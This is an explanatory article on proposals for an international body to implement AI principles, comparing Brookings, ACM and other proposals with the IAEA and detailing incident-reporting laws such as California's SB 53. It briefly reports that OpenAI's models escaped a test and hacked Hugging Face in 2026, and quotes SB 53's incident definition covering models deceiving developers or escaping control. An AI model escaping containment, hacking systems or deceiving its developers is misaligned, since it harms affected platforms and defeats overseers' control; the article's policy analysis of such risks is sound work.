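# Proposals for an international body to put AI principles into practice, and how they compare with the International Atomic Energy Agency

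## What are AI principles, and what does it take to put them into practice?

AI principles are general statements of how people should build and use artificial intelligence. For example, systems should be safe, and someone refused a loan by an automated system should be able to find out why. Governments, companies and professional societies have written many such principles. The main intergovernmental sets come from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries; UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture; and the G7 group of large economies. These sets overlap heavily, and none includes a settled way to tell whether a particular company or government has complied.

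Some writers and institutions want an international body to put AI principles into practice. Authors at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, have made proposals, as have the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society with its own principles, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Their proposals differ, but such a body is usually compared with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons.

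### What governments have agreed

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is the oldest of the intergovernmental texts. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Five more recommendations cover government policy, from research funding to help for displaced workers. In 2024 ministers revised the text to deal with misinformation and deliberate misuse, and added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves badly.

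The OECD says that those who build or operate AI should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". Few would disagree with this, but it is hard to enforce because the text does not specify what anyone must disclose, by when, or who decides whether the disclosure was good enough. It covers both a bank with a credit-scoring tool and a laboratory that has lost control of an experimental model. An OECD committee must report on implementation within five years of a revision and at least every ten years after that, but it reviews progress on the Recommendation as a whole and does not judge individual companies.

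All 193 member states adopted UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. It is much longer than the OECD text, with ten principles and eleven policy areas, among them gender, culture and the environment. It is also blunter in places, saying that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and that no state should give an AI system legal personality. The Recommendation calls on states and international organisations to write standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that assessors can determine who complies, but it does not set those levels itself. States apply it voluntarily and monitor their own policies, while UNESCO offers methods for assessing a country's readiness and the ethical impact of a system.

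The G7 started its Hiroshima Process at its May 2023 summit. By that October, its leaders had agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code for developers, according to the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is aimed at organisations that build the most advanced models, and it is more technically detailed than the OECD or UNESCO texts. Under the code, developers should test whether their models can help with biological weapons, hack or copy themselves, and should publish a report with each significant release. They should also "work towards" reporting incidents to one another, to governments and to the public, but the code doesn't define an incident, set a deadline or include a penalty. Each jurisdiction may carry out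 the actions in its own way, and the G7 promised only to develop proposals for monitoring.

Some of this vagueness was probably necessary to reach agreement. A text that 193 governments can adopt has to leave room for their different views of what transparency requires.

### From a principle to a rule

Putting a principle into practice means adding what these texts leave out. Someone must have a specific duty, and there must be a test of whether they met it that is clear enough for two competent people to usually reach the same answer. Someone outside the organisation needs access to the evidence, someone needs the authority to judge it, and failure has to carry a consequence.

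A legislator who wants to enforce a principle such as transparency has to decide what developers should disclose, to whom and how fast. One reasonable rule is that a company should tell the authorities promptly when its AI is involved in a serious accident, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, makes this law.

The duty applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

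The test is the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four branches:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true, which in the Act means a single incident of certain kinds that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage;
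- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Act is weakest on evidence. A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. The Act gives the Office no power of its own to inspect a developer's logs. It relies instead on the developer's honesty, reports from the public and whistleblower protection for safety staff.

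The Office reviews the reports, but only the Attorney General can sue. A court can then fine large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine for failing to do so. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so the principle of transparency is put into practice as confidential reporting to one state office. From 2027, the Office must also produce an anonymised yearly summary.

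An early trial of the definition came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law's definition, losing control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. Whether the deadline is three days or fifteen makes no difference for an event that falls outside the definition. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had earlier opposed.

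Other lawmakers have turned much the same principle into different rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, developers who sign a voluntary code of practice accept the deadlines in its safety and security chapter. The fines come from the binding AI Act behind the code, and the maximum is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

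| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic damage | Nearly the same | Also cyberattacks, disrupted infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights |
| When the clock starts | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | Developer learns that its model was involved |
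| Normal time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

Under the EU code, the Hugging Face hack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. That assumes the AI Act applies to the incident, but Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest this.

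The table shows trade-offs rather than a ranking. With a short deadline, officials learn of an incident while they can still act, but the first report may contain little more than a guess. The EU code addresses this with an initial report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A country with a small regulator might prefer fewer and fuller reports. One that worries about copycat attacks will keep reports secret, and one that wants outside researchers to learn from failures will publish more. The rules also differ on evidence. The European Commission's *Article 73*, a part of the AI Act on high-risk systems, requires a company to inform the authorities before it alters a system in any way that could obscure the cause of an incident, while SB 53 has no such rule. Even a detailed text leaves gaps. *EU AI Act*, by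 the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the EU code does not answer.

### Kinds of agreement and kinds of body

States can write an agreement down in several forms, and the form determines what happens when someone ignores it.

A treaty binds the states that join it, and usually affects companies only once those states pass laws to carry it out. A non-binding agreement, such as the UNESCO text or the G7 code, is a political promise. The OECD can issue Decisions, which legally bind every member that does not abstain, or Recommendations, which carry an expectation that governments will do their best. Its members chose a Recommendation for AI.

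A technical standard is a published specification of how to build, measure or test something. It could define the fields of an incident report or a scale of severity. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but the distinction between voluntary and binding is less clear in practice. The EU code, for example, is voluntary, but its purpose is to help companies comply with binding law, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

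International bodies differ in the same way, and "an international body for AI" could mean any of several. Incident reporting shows how far apart they are:

- A body that convenes gets governments into a room, where they might agree that companies should report incidents.
- A scientific body, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would assess what researchers have learned from the reports.
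- A standards body, like the International Organization for Standardization, would write the common form.
- A certifier would examine a company's reporting system and issue a certificate, ideally one that other countries accept.
- An inspectorate would compare the company's logs with what it reported.

A single organisation can do several of these jobs. But governments have to do little more than attend a convening body's meetings, whereas they have to consent to an inspectorate looking at things they or their companies would rather keep private. An article in The Conversation lists uncertainty about what such an organisation would do among the main obstacles to creating one, along with rivalry between the major powers and the unsettled role of private companies.

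### Why act internationally at all?

The most intuitive argument for an international body is that harm crosses borders. A company can train a model in one country and sell it in a hundred others, most of which have no authority over the developer. Under SB 53, California officials may pass an incident report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law doesn't list foreign governments, so it would provide no route for a report to reach the Kenyan government if a Californian model injured people in Kenya.

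Duplicated rules are a second worry. A developer operating in California, New York and Europe may have to report one event to three authorities, with different deadlines and slightly different definitions. This burdens companies and makes the reports harder to learn from. Incidents are reported inconsistently "if at all", according to the Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (July 2026), and without shared categories it is nearly impossible to compare risks between countries. Still, duplication does not by itself require a new institution. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead of its own, and countries could recognise one another's rules in a similar way.

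Another fear is that governments will compete to regulate less, each hoping to attract companies that stricter places drive away. The American evidence is mixed. As Pho recounted, California's governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Opponents of SB 1047 had warned that it would push AI companies out of the state. Yet New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York's law sets a much tighter deadline and covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a developer cannot escape it simply by moving its offices. That looks more like imitation than a race to the bottom. It is less clear whether countries would behave like American states, particularly where they see AI as a source of military advantage.

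But national and regional regulators already exist and can act sooner. They have laws, courts and the power to fine. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Citing Euronews, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office wrote to both companies about that summer's incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who told reporters in September that the AI Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper", and reports that in extreme cases the Commission could order a model's recall.

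No proposed global agency could have moved that fast, because none has a treaty, a budget or staff. But the EU is itself a union of 27 states, so its record also shows that governments can enforce rules jointly when they already share institutions. A rule can also have effects abroad without worldwide consent. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that the way California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. This influence is part of what countries with no say in California's or the EU's rules object to.

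Governments can pursue more than one course at once. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026, while the Commission was still questioning the two companies, Brussels was also considering a global deal on AI after the US midterm elections. The Atlantic Council article says such political agreement will probably be slow, and suggests that technical bodies start on common reporting standards without waiting for it.

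## What have Brookings authors proposed?

Brookings publishes the work of individual scholars and has not itself proposed anything for AI. A note under each article says the views are the authors' own. Most of its writing on international AI governance comes from one small group, which wants a network of cooperating bodies and opposes a central agency. In two articles, one on military AI and one on standards, other authors propose stricter arrangements.

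### Treaties on military AI

Allen and West (2021), in *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence*, called for agreements on how countries use AI in war. John R. Allen, a retired general, was president of Brookings at the time, but the usual note that views are the authors' own still applied.

They took as precedents the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, landmines, outer space and prisoners of war, which governments signed despite deep distrust of one another. They wanted negotiations to start early, before armed forces had built AI into their plans. Under the proposed treaties, people would make the final decisions on missile launches and drone attacks, and AI would be kept out of the command systems for nuclear weapons. Countries would agree not to make unprovoked attacks on power grids, hospitals or financial networks, and would share more about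 how they test AI weapons. Military decisions that rely on AI would have to respect human rights and protect civilians. Experts would exchange information and carry out "periodic site inspections" to verify compliance.

Those inspections are the closest that any of these authors come to proposing something like the IAEA. Allen and West did not say who would employ the inspectors or what they would inspect, and the precedents don't make this clear, since the chemical weapons treaty has an inspectorate and the biological weapons treaty has none. The rule on nuclear command looks especially hard to check, because no nuclear power is likely to let foreigners examine its command systems. Allen and West also thought that China and Russia had to take part, or democracies would restrain themselves while their adversaries did not.

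### Cooperation without a new agency

Most of the other texts come from the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which Brookings runs with the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. The forum brings experts together with senior officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US, according to Brookings' *The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*.

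Five of its researchers, Cameron Kerry, Joshua Meltzer, Andrea Renda, Alex Engler and Rosanna Fanni, wrote the forum's 2021 report, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*. It gives seven reasons to cooperate, of which four are economic and none is the risk of losing control of an AI system. Research costs less when countries pool data, computing power and talent. Divergent rules force companies to build several versions of a product, which hurts small firms most. Common rules would let a specialist firm sell one component everywhere, so that a single product could combine a Canadian language model with Japanese video analysis. Trade barriers would shrink the market for everyone. The other three reasons are trust in responsible AI, joint work on problems such as climate change, and the defence of democracy and human rights against regimes such as China's.

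The 2021 report has fifteen recommendations, in three areas:

- **Regulation.** Governments should agree on a definition of AI and a way to grade risks, and rule out a short list of uses, such as social scoring by governments. They should also work together on auditing and pool what they learn from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.
- **Standards.** They should pay for academics and others to take part in standards bodies, and extend trade rules on standards from goods to services. They should encourage China to participate, but agree on costs for anyone who uses these bodies to stall.
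- **Research.** They should set up a large joint project, perhaps like CERN or the Human Genome Project, which would also show how their different rules work together on a real system.

A common definition and shared audit criteria would help put AI principles into practice, because auditors in different countries could judge a system in the same way. National governments would remain responsible for legal duties, access to evidence and penalties. Kerry and colleagues did not want complete harmonisation, because countries differ in laws, economies and priorities.

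### Should the UN govern AI?

After the release of ChatGPT, the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (HLAB) concluded in an interim report that the world needed a global framework. In *Should the UN govern global AI?*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024) agreed that the UN had an essential role, because it can convene more countries than the G7 or OECD and can help poorer ones get access to AI. But they did not think a single governing body should be the goal "within the foreseeable future". They argued that there was still much to learn about AI, and that people would have to work out its risks one use at a time, with the companies that build it.

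They also warned that setting up bodies like the IAEA had been "the work of decades". This is true of the IAEA's inspection system, which grew over decades, but the agency itself opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it.

After a draft of the HLAB's final report leaked that summer, Kerry (2024) responded with a sharper article, *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*. Kerry distinguished global cooperation, which was already extensive, from global governance, and argued that anyone who wants a new layer of governance should first name a task that nobody is doing. In Kerry's view, the draft did this for access to AI in poorer countries but not for managing risks or aligning national laws. Kerry therefore opposed a UN forum that would set the framework for safety standards and a UN exchange that would evaluate standards written elsewhere.

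The draft's main evidence of a gap was that the G7 countries had joined all seven major international AI agreements made outside the UN, while 118 countries had joined none. Kerry replied that the G7 countries naturally went first, since AI had advanced furthest there, and that small groups of similar countries move faster. Others take part indirectly, for example as guests at G7 summits. The point about speed doesn't address the complaint about representation, and a guest has little say over the final text, even if its citizens will depend on the models the text covers.

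Kerry also observed that only a small group of experts has most of the data about AI, and concluded that the field was "far from ripe for centralized governance". The same observation could support centralized governance, because if a few companies hold the important information, a body with the power to demand it may be the only way for most governments to see it.

UN member states moved partway towards Kerry's position. As Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) recount in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, their September 2024 agreement provided for a scientific panel and a series of global dialogues, but not for a UN-managed capacity-building fund or a new UN body to coordinate standards. However, Camelli and de Mooij (2026), writing at New York University, argue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN must lead.

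### The Global Partnership on AI

Governments have already tried once to set up an international body to put AI principles into practice, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). *A new institution for governing AI?* (Wyckoff, 2024) recounts GPAI's history and draws lessons from it for the UN. Andrew Wyckoff, one of the forum's authors, used to head the OECD directorate responsible for AI policy, and his account is favorable to the OECD.

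Canada used its G7 presidency to propose an International Panel on AI, similar to the panel that assesses climate science. France joined in, and every G7 member except the United States supported the plan. The Trump administration began supporting it in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The administration disliked any association with climate change, so the panel became a partnership. At American urging, the OECD hosted the secretariat, and the OECD's AI principles became the partnership's foundation. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 with 15 members.

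GPAI's structure caused trouble early. Canada and France had wanted an independent institution that they would lead, and they set up centres in Montreal and Paris to run the expert groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. Although the secretariat was at the OECD, the two founders organised all the substantive work. Other members had no clear way to contribute and came to see it as somebody else's project.

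Funding was also short. To attract members, the founders had let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Governments that wanted to pay found it almost impossible to give money to a centre belonging to another government. Staff left often, and the work slowed. Wyckoff estimates that any new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

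In Wyckoff's account, GPAI's worst problem was disagreement over its mission. Experts joined because they thought they would recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that policy was a job for governments and that GPAI should supply practical tools to carry it out. The experts grew frustrated and produced little that anyone could use. Meanwhile, the OECD's own experts wrote a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems, and began developing a method for tracking incidents.

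GPAI did nearly double its membership, to 29 countries, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. In July 2024 the OECD announced that GPAI would merge with its own AI work. The combined group keeps the GPAI name and covers 44 countries, and GPAI's experts join the OECD's network. The group's money comes from regular dues, plus voluntary contributions for particular projects.

Wyckoff advised the UN to bring existing groups together, to use a body with a proven record instead of founding another, and not to sacrifice speed and ability for inclusiveness. Wyckoff also thinks overlapping groups of institutions have replaced the treaty organisations that governments founded after 1945.

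GPAI's history supports only part of this. Compulsory dues and a clear written mandate would have prevented most of GPAI's troubles, and the OECD, which rescued it, is a treaty organisation with compulsory dues. GPAI had no power over any company, so its failure is poor evidence about whether an inspectorate would work. It is better evidence that politicians should agree on what a body is for before they launch it, whether it is a small secretariat or a large agency.

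### A network instead of an agency

Kerry, Meltzer, Renda and Wyckoff make the fullest case for the network model in their 2025 paper on network architecture. They argue that AI has many uses, that even its developers cannot fully predict what a model will do, and that other people can change a model after release by training it further. They conclude that rules need frequent revision, with help from the companies and researchers who know the systems.

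The United States, China and other powers treat AI as a strategic asset, so close cooperation is realistic mainly among like-minded countries. A body that included every country could do only what all of them accepted. Kerry and colleagues conclude that different groups should take on different tasks, and think this is already happening.

| Body | Its main tasks in the network | How it connects to the rest |
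|---|---|---|
| G7 | Starts initiatives among a few wealthy countries | Passes them to the OECD and invites other governments to sign up |
| OECD, with GPAI | Research, definitions, company reporting, incident tracking | Turns G7 ideas into tools that 44 governments share |
| AI safety institutes | Test models and develop methods for assessing risk | Align their methods and recognise one another's work |
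| Standards bodies | Write technical specifications | Lawmakers and companies in different countries can use the same ones |
| UN | Helps poorer countries gain access to AI; hosts the scientific panel and dialogue | Reaches countries outside the smaller groups |
| National governments and the EU | Make and enforce law | Copy from one another and try to keep their rules compatible |

The Hiroshima code is an example of governments and international bodies building on each other's work. The United States and the EU agreed to draft a code of conduct, and the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers. The G7, under Japan's presidency, turned this work into its code in 2023. By early 2025, 49 more governments supported it, and the OECD had developed a system for companies to report how they follow it.

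Kerry and colleagues reject the IAEA-like agency that the UN Secretary-General and OpenAI's founders had called for. They argue that bureaucracy and geopolitical tension would slow it down, and that no single body could have the capacity to do the whole job. They prefer a network, in which several groups can try different approaches to the same problem and the others can carry on if some fail. They add that nuclear energy never had as wide a range of uses as AI. They don't make clear whether they oppose a central agency only for now or permanently. They call consolidation "premature", but also say that networks will remain the only form of cooperation that can keep up with AI.

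Their model is the internet, which works without a central governing body. Separate organisations look after its technical standards, names and numbers. One of them, ICANN, manages domain names and answers to a wide range of users and companies (Kerry took part in its reform, first as a US official and then as a lawyer). The authors admit that this system also let harmful information spread and left engineers to add security later. They do not discuss how enforcement differs. Internet protocols are largely self-enforcing, because a computer that ignores them cannot exchange data with the others, whereas a developer that ignores the Hiroshima code can go on selling its model.

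The paper discloses that Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, and that they and Google support CEPS. The authors state that no donation influenced their findings. The funding doesn't make the argument wrong, but an international inspectorate would probably inspect all three companies.

### What happens when members disagree

The network has moved quickly, at least on voluntary measures. The G7 took about five months to agree on the Hiroshima code. A year after the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, several countries had founded safety institutes and announced a network to link them. Negotiations among all 193 UN members could hardly have moved as fast. But the EU's AI Office relied on legal powers to demand answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is itself a central agency within the EU.

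Voluntary efforts can also lose their sponsors. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the Hiroshima reporting system was updated in May 2026, but that the G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention it. A defender of networks could reply that the reporting system continued anyway.

Disagreement is a harder problem. If the American safety institute found a model acceptable and the EU's AI Office found it dangerous, each could act only within its own jurisdiction, and governments elsewhere, such as Kenya's or Indonesia's, would have to decide which to believe. Kerry and colleagues want institutes to recognise one another's work, but this helps only as long as they agree. Having many bodies is useful if one of them is slow or badly run, but less so if they all depend on the same few companies for information.

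A state can also stay out. China signed the declaration at the first safety summit but not the one at the second, in Seoul, and has since built its own institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably be based in Shanghai. The United States leads a separate group of 24 signatories on supply chains for chips and AI. At the forum's meeting that month, several participants worried that the two groups would deepen the split.

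No central agency could force China or the United States to join either, but members of an agency can agree in advance on who decides whether one of them has broken a rule and what happens next. The 2025 paper has no equivalent procedure.

Komaitis (2026), who does not write for Brookings, proposes a version of the network that deals with part of this in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. Komaitis points out that a few companies control most of the computing power and expertise in AI, so governments risk relying on those companies for the evidence needed to regulate them. Komaitis wants countries to build their own testing centres first and then connect them through common methods, accreditation and controlled access to models.

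The precedent is the network of emergency teams in computer security. After the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, separate teams formed in many countries and sectors, and a forum linked them from 1990. This precedent fits AI better than ICANN does, because the teams dealt with accidents and attacks. However, it does not show how a testing centre in Nairobi would get access to a model if the developer refused.

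Komaitis was responding to a September 2026 call from more than 30 countries, most of them European, for mandatory tests of frontier models before release. The countries also wanted to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Finland and Norway, which led the call, are OECD members, so some governments inside the network no longer seem to think the network is enough.

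### What changed in 2026

The forum's 2026 papers keep to the network model but give more attention to its drawbacks. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) discusses a draft report that sorts AI policy instruments into layers, from the abstract to the practical. The number of layers grew from eight in 2020 to 15 in 2025. To address this, the draft proposes mapping how the instruments relate, with a few well-known ones serving as "anchors" that others "hook" onto. A company could then see, for instance, that following one framework already meets most of the requirements of another.

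The two papers also summarise private discussions, and the anonymous participants' views are not necessarily the authors'. Some participants complained that reconciling overlapping rules takes effort away from improving safety practices, especially in small organisations. Others feared that a single set of rules would be weakened until everyone could accept it. Participants also said that voluntary frameworks depend on disclosure by companies, which is a weakness because companies can stop disclosing.

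Singapore has put AI principles into practice on a small scale. It provides free software for testing AI and matches companies with outside testers for particular problems, such as discrimination in hiring. Demand was strong enough that it added an accreditation scheme for the testers. Singapore did this without a new law, and companies choose whether to take part.

Events have partly supported Kerry on the UN. Before the first global dialogue in July 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues. One participant in the forum thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. But participants generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the safety institutes. Neither paper settles who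 would pay for these evaluators or give them access.

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator who writes separately from the forum, proposes a larger departure. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. In *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*, Wheeler (2026) would accept the offer on two conditions. Governments and civil society must take part alongside the companies, and the standards must be enforceable, because a voluntary standard is "only a suggestion".

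Wheeler takes his precedents from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them can end up on a blacklist that damages their access to financial markets. The Basel Committee writes rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. In both cases an international group agrees on the standard, and the pressure to comply comes from national authorities or the market, without an international inspectorate. A similar arrangement would give the network some of the enforcement it lacks.

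But Wheeler is mainly concerned with competition. The standards would require companies to give other developers fair access to models and computing power, and to accept audits of their conduct. Wheeler does not explain how the same method would work for dangerous capabilities, or what would serve as a blacklist for a country whose AI companies everyone else depends on.

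## What have the ACM and researchers in its venues proposed?

The ACM's policy committees publish principles for AI in the society's name. In 2018, two researchers proposed an international AI agency at one of the ACM's academic conferences, but they were not speaking for the society.

### The society's own principles

In October 2022 the ACM's US and European policy committees issued a *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022). It covers software that makes or recommends decisions about people, for example in hiring, lending, health care and criminal justice, whether or not the software uses AI. The ACM (2022) lists nine principles. Those who build a system should have the competence and authority to do so, and they should limit the harm it causes and protect security and privacy. The system should be transparent, explainable and well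 maintained. People should be able to challenge and audit its decisions, and some organisation must answer for them. Developers should also limit the system's environmental impact.

Most of the duties fall on the organisations that build or use these systems. They need a scientific basis for what the software does, so they should not deploy a program that guesses personality from photographs of faces. They should assess likely harm, especially discrimination, before they deploy a system. They should log the errors they find and fix, and record their data, models and decisions so that an auditor can reproduce a result.

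The committees ask less of governments. They say lawmakers should make audit trails compulsory, and regulators should encourage ways for people to question a decision and seek redress. They also say systems that critically affect life and well-being should have to pass independent checks. They suggest sorting systems into tiers by impact, with stricter transparency rules for the higher tiers.

The statement's proposals would greatly help someone refused a loan by an automated system. The bank would have a record of how the decision was made and would be responsible for it even if nobody could explain the algorithm in detail. Its strongest provisions are on evidence, the weakest part of California's SB 53. Under the statement, companies may limit access to qualified people to protect privacy or trade secrets, but they may not use secrecy to exclude outside examiners. They should also give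 testers technical access and drop any terms of service that discourage them from publishing results.

But the committees do not specify who would choose the auditors, what counts as passing, or what happens to a company that fails. They leave liability to the law and describe the principles as "inspirational".

The second set, from June 2023, responds to ChatGPT and similar systems. Four of its eight principles adapt the earlier ones on transparency, auditing, the environment and security. The other four are new and cover ownership, limits on use, control of personal data, and the correction of errors, according to *GenAI* (2023), a post by ACM's AI interest group, SIGAI.

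The principle on limits goes furthest towards regulation. It would allow a high-risk system to operate only with adequate safeguards, including human oversight, and only if there is "clear consensus among relevant stakeholders" that the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. Taken literally, this test would let a single group block a product by objecting. A regulator would first have to decide who the stakeholders are.

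BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023) quotes two of the authors, Jeanna Matthews and Ravi Jain. Matthews favoured mandatory risk management for the uses most likely to cause severe harm, with risk levels like those in the draft EU AI Act. Jain thought it unclear who should be liable for what a model produces, and said the law needed to settle this quickly. The authors' intended readers included lawmakers in Washington, and the ACM was working with the office of Senator Chuck Schumer. The ACM did not join calls for a pause in AI research.

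### Has the ACM called for an international body?

Neither set of principles proposes an international body. The ACM came closest in the summer of 2023, when it warned in a short bulletin on generative AI that the risks required a "rapid, internationally coordinated response". One of the bulletin's two lead authors, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, wanted "swift and global policy action", according to insideBIGDATA's *What Does the Commercialization of Generative AI Mean for Society?* (2023).

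The bulletin takes a firmer position on consequences than the 2022 statement. It recommends holding irresponsible companies legally liable and applying controls across the whole supply chain, from the underlying model to the finished product. However, it doesn't name an institution to coordinate the response, and the ACM says the series is meant primarily to inform readers, not to advocate specific policies.

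Since then the society has mostly advised institutions that others set up. In February 2025 its European committee sent comments to the UN on the planned scientific panel on AI, according to the ACM's list of its policy papers. According to ACM's *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the same committee sent recommendations for the EU's code of practice at the European Commission's invitation, and several went into the code. Wendy Hall, a former ACM president, co-wrote a call for an international agency in 2026, but former presidents do not set the society's policy.

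### The proposal for an IAIO

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Olivia Erdélyi, who studies regulation, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization (IAIO). The paper appeared at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which the ACM runs with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Trager and colleagues later used the name IAIO for a different body.

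They expected countries to regulate AI separately and adopt conflicting rules, even though each country's rules would affect people elsewhere. They wanted governments to coordinate early, because a government that has already passed its own law can rarely undo it without political damage. As a warning, they cited the financial crisis, which regulators had not been ready for.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith also drew on research into why international rules fail. Countries may disagree about what the problem is, or negotiators may settle for vague language that each country interprets in its own way. An influential domestic group may also be left out of the negotiations and later block the result, as an AI company could by lobbying its own legislature. They therefore wanted experts from government, industry and universities to help design the IAIO, with regular consultations afterwards.

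The form of the body depended on how binding the rules should be. Under the definition they adopted, hard law is precise and legally binding, and a third party has the power to interpret and enforce it. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. They weighed six trade-offs between a formal body with hard law and an informal one with soft law.

| Trade-off | In favour of a formal body | In favour of an informal start |
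|---|---|---|
| Binding or flexible commitments | No country can escape the effects of AI, and violations are hard to detect | Nobody yet knows what problems AI will cause |
| Shared authority or national control | Countries will be tempted to cheat, so they will eventually need strong oversight | AI matters to national security, and states will not give up control |
| Open or guarded information | Members need information to check that others comply | States rarely share details of powerful technology |
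| Lower costs later or now | Standard procedures save effort over time | Agreement on hard law is remote, and a response is urgent |
| Large or small administration | Binding rules need staff to settle disputes and enforce decisions | The first tasks are only to agree on purpose, members and agenda |
| Routine work or uncertainty | Fixed procedures suit familiar problems | AI is new, and members will disagree about it |

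They conceded that an organisation with power to make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would suit the job better, but did not propose one because states would not accept it yet. The IAIO would instead start as an informal organisation of governments that hosts discussion and publishes non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards for national lawmakers.

The body might gain binding powers later. Their precedent was the GATT, a 1947 trade agreement that gradually became the World Trade Organization (WTO). But they noted that some bodies, such as the Basel Committee on bank regulation, succeed by staying informal, and they left the decision to governments.

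In its first form, the IAIO could help countries write similar duties and tests, but it could not demand evidence or penalise anyone. Erdélyi and Goldsmith argue for binding rules partly because violations are hard to detect, but they describe no method of detecting them, which an inspectorate would have to work out first.

### How the proposal changed

By 2020 several organisations had taken up AI policy. In a revised version of the paper, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) wrote that a new body was "not necessarily the best and surely not the only option". If an existing one could do the job, they thought, adding another would be counterproductive. They considered four candidates:

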